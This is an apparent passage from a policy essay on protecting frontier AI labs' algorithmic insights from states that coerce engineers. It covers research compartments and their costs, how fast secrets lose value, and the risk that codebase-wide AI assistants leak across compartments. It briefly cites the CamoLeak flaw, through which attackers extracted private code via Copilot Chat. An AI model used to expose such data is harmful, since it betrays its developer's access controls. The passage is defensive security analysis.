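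Within those 227 companies, the average share was 20.5 percent for patents developed in the US, 19.1 percent for those from countries with weak protection and 16.1 percent for those from other foreign countries. After allowing for differences between companies and years, patents from countries with weak protection received about 8 percent fewer internal citations than American ones, while those from other foreign countries received about 25 percent fewer. The companies seem to have sent abroad work that depended heavily on what they knew at home.

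The data show how companies arranged their research, but not whether the arrangement prevented theft. The 34 countries listed as having weak protection also include Spain and Israel, so the result isn't specifically about China. Quan and Chesbrough (2010), in *Hierarchical Segmentation of R&D Process and Intellectual Property Protection*, looked more closely at China through a small survey and three case studies. They concluded that dividing research into levels can protect it effectively, and that organizing research in modules, as many information technology companies do, can make this easier.

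All this evidence concerns commercial imitators. A state that wants to build frontier AI may already have many skilled people and the other half of the knowledge. It can also use what one engineer tells it to choose the next, so the two losses are no longer independent. In *Protecting and Capitalizing on Intellectual Property and the Types of Research Conducted*, a survey published by the US National Academies, research managers often said that good relations with local authorities were very important for protecting their secrets in China. Such relations would not protect an AI developer if those authorities were the ones seeking its secrets.

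Training methods are also harder to divide than software for a particular chip, because a better way to filter data or schedule a training run tends to work on other developers' models too. A developer could give a foreign office work that depends on the developer's internal tools, but this would protect only the insights that need those tools.

### What dividing knowledge costs

A company can lose efficiency when it stops employees who could help each other from talking. *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing* (Rønde, 2001) models companies that risk losing secrets when rivals hire their staff. In the model, limiting the number of people who share a secret can be profitable even if it makes the company less efficient. The benefit is greatest when the loss of efficiency is small and competition is neither very strong nor very weak.

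In the same model, a company does better to give employees different information than to give some employees more than others. Spreading knowledge evenly also helps against compulsion, because a state gains less by compelling any one person. It can easily tell whom to target when a few senior people know everything and everyone else knows little. In most research groups, the most senior people do have the broadest knowledge.

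OpenAI has reportedly tried a simple version of compartments. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had limited knowledge of some projects to approved staff, who had to check that a colleague belonged to the same group before discussing the work in shared offices. During the development of the o1 model, staff called this group a "tent". Such a rule keeps the secret from most of the company but doesn't divide it among the people inside the tent, any of whom may be able to explain the whole project.

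*Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), a study of Hewlett-Packard's research arm, gives some idea of how restrictions affect staff. Staff complained more often that secrecy caused delays than that it led to poor decisions or hindered creativity, which the researchers had expected to be the main complaints. In one project, encryption rules made it hard for partners in different places to exchange messages, and they couldn't easily solve the problem by talking informally.

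Delay matters because a head start also protects a company. *Knowledge protection in firms* cites a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial research labs, in which most industries relied more on secrecy and a head start than on patents. A restriction that preserves the secret but delays work by six months may leave a company no further ahead than if the secret had leaked. Hewlett-Packard instead relied largely on training and trust, which is a reasonable approach to careless or dishonest employees but does not protect against a loyal employee talking under threat.

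The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed on compartments in principle and largely agreed on the first two levels, which are ordinary good practice. They disagreed much more about the costly measures above those levels, both over productivity, as described earlier, and over physical defences such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Several experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these defences were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

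For the narrower problem of a compelled engineer, the sceptics have the better case. Soundproofing stops a microphone across the street, but a state that can question the engineer doesn't need one. Keeping groups small and giving fewer people an overview addresses the threat more directly and doesn't require a new building. The fifth level's requirement that staff work in secure premises and accept travel limits would also help by keeping her out of reach, but it would be much more burdensome.

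### How much a compelled insight is worth

A state with suitable machines can run stolen weights immediately. It has to train a model to benefit from an algorithmic insight, but it can use the insight in every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback. Someone who learned the technique before its publication could have made each of their later language models much more useful.

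The state also needs computing power, data and engineers to benefit from the insight. An insight that saves $188 million on a $1 billion training run saves only $1.9 million for somebody who can afford a $10 million run. A state without large data centres could still pass the insight to an ally or sell it.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek illustrates how ideas can partly make up for scarce hardware, and how much hardware is still necessary. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion, so a competitor with only DeepSeek's methods and $5.6 million would have struggled to repeat the result.

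The estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months is also an average over a period that ended in 2023. In November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements from that period in small models and could account for only a small part of the estimated gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older architecture with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. For small models, efficiency had improved far more slowly than the average suggested.

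If this is right, the value of a compelled insight depends even more on who receives it. The same method could save a fifth of the cost of a frontier training run but hardly anything in a university laboratory. The example of ten equal ideas would also be too simple, because one or two ideas might account for most of a year's progress. The captor's gain would then depend mainly on whether the engineer in custody knows them.

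Rivals would eventually discover many algorithmic secrets on their own. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies and reported in 1985 that detailed information about a new product or process generally reached competitors within about a year. AI developers may have less time when the product itself reveals the idea. OpenAI released the first version of o1, which reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. About four months later, DeepSeek published a competitive reasoning model and a description of its training.

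Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle change to training may leave no visible trace, so its owner could keep the advantage for years. A state has more reason to question an engineer about hidden changes like this, since it can learn the more visible ideas by using the product. The company should therefore focus on protecting the secrets that customers can't infer.

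The damage a former employee can do still shrinks with time. If competitors will probably discover a method within a year, her knowledge of it six months after leaving is worth at most about half as much to a state as it was on her last day. This is an average, and the secrets that stay valuable longest are likely to be those that outsiders can't see.

Some skills are hard to put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that tried to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. None succeeded from written instructions alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one, partly because those people could not say in advance which details mattered.

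Training a large model probably involves similar skill. An engineer may recognize an unstable run from the shape of a graph without being able to give a rule for it. A short interrogation at an airport would therefore miss part of what she knows, which offers some protection. But the difficulty of explaining her skill protects the company better than it protects her, because it also gives a state determined to use her knowledge a reason to keep her for months or make her work for it.

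### AI systems that do the research

AI systems could reduce what any employee has to know. If they propose a method, test it and add it to the training code, the engineer supervising them might learn only that the new run costs 10 percent less, and so couldn't explain the method if compelled. The method would exist mainly in files on the developer's own machines, where encryption, attested key release and a quorum could protect it much as they protect weights.

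Developers would have to give up some understanding to gain this protection. Someone has to learn each method an AI system finds in order to check that it is safe and works as described. A company could divide this work so that each reviewer sees only a few methods, but it would still need people who can notice when two changes that are harmless alone are dangerous together.

The more immediate danger is that an AI assistant able to search a company's entire codebase may reveal one team's methods to a member of another team who has no permission to open the files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count this among their 44 routes, and security staff at frontier developers told them they were increasingly worried about it. In 2025, researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, called CamoLeak, let attackers extract source code and passwords from private projects.

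An officer could compel an engineer to ask the assistant for the ten changes that most improved the latest model and how to reproduce each one. She wouldn't need to exploit a flaw. A task that might have taken her months of reading and awkward questions would take a few minutes, and the answer would include explanations she couldn't have given herself. The assistant would combine knowledge from separate compartments, as a research director does, for anyone with a login.

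To prevent this, a company has to give the assistant the same access limits as the person using it. Dr. Chen's assistant should be able to search only her compartment's files. Filtering its answers is less reliable, because she could ask for a secret in small pieces or in different words. The company also shouldn't train a shared assistant on several compartments' code, since the model might then reproduce the methods from its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, from level 2 up, companies control the use of insights as training data. At level 4, they would forbid developers working with sensitive insights from using coding assistants that run on outside companies' servers.

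AI systems that carry out research are harder to confine to one compartment. A system designing the next model will work best if it can combine every team's results. Giving it full access may be safer than giving a research director the same access, because a director can be detained at an airport and the system can't. This holds only if no one can extract the information just by querying the system. The company could require two people to approve any request for an explanation that crosses compartments, and log the answer. This would restore a form of the two-person rule for knowledge, but only for information that the system holds and its users have not yet learned.
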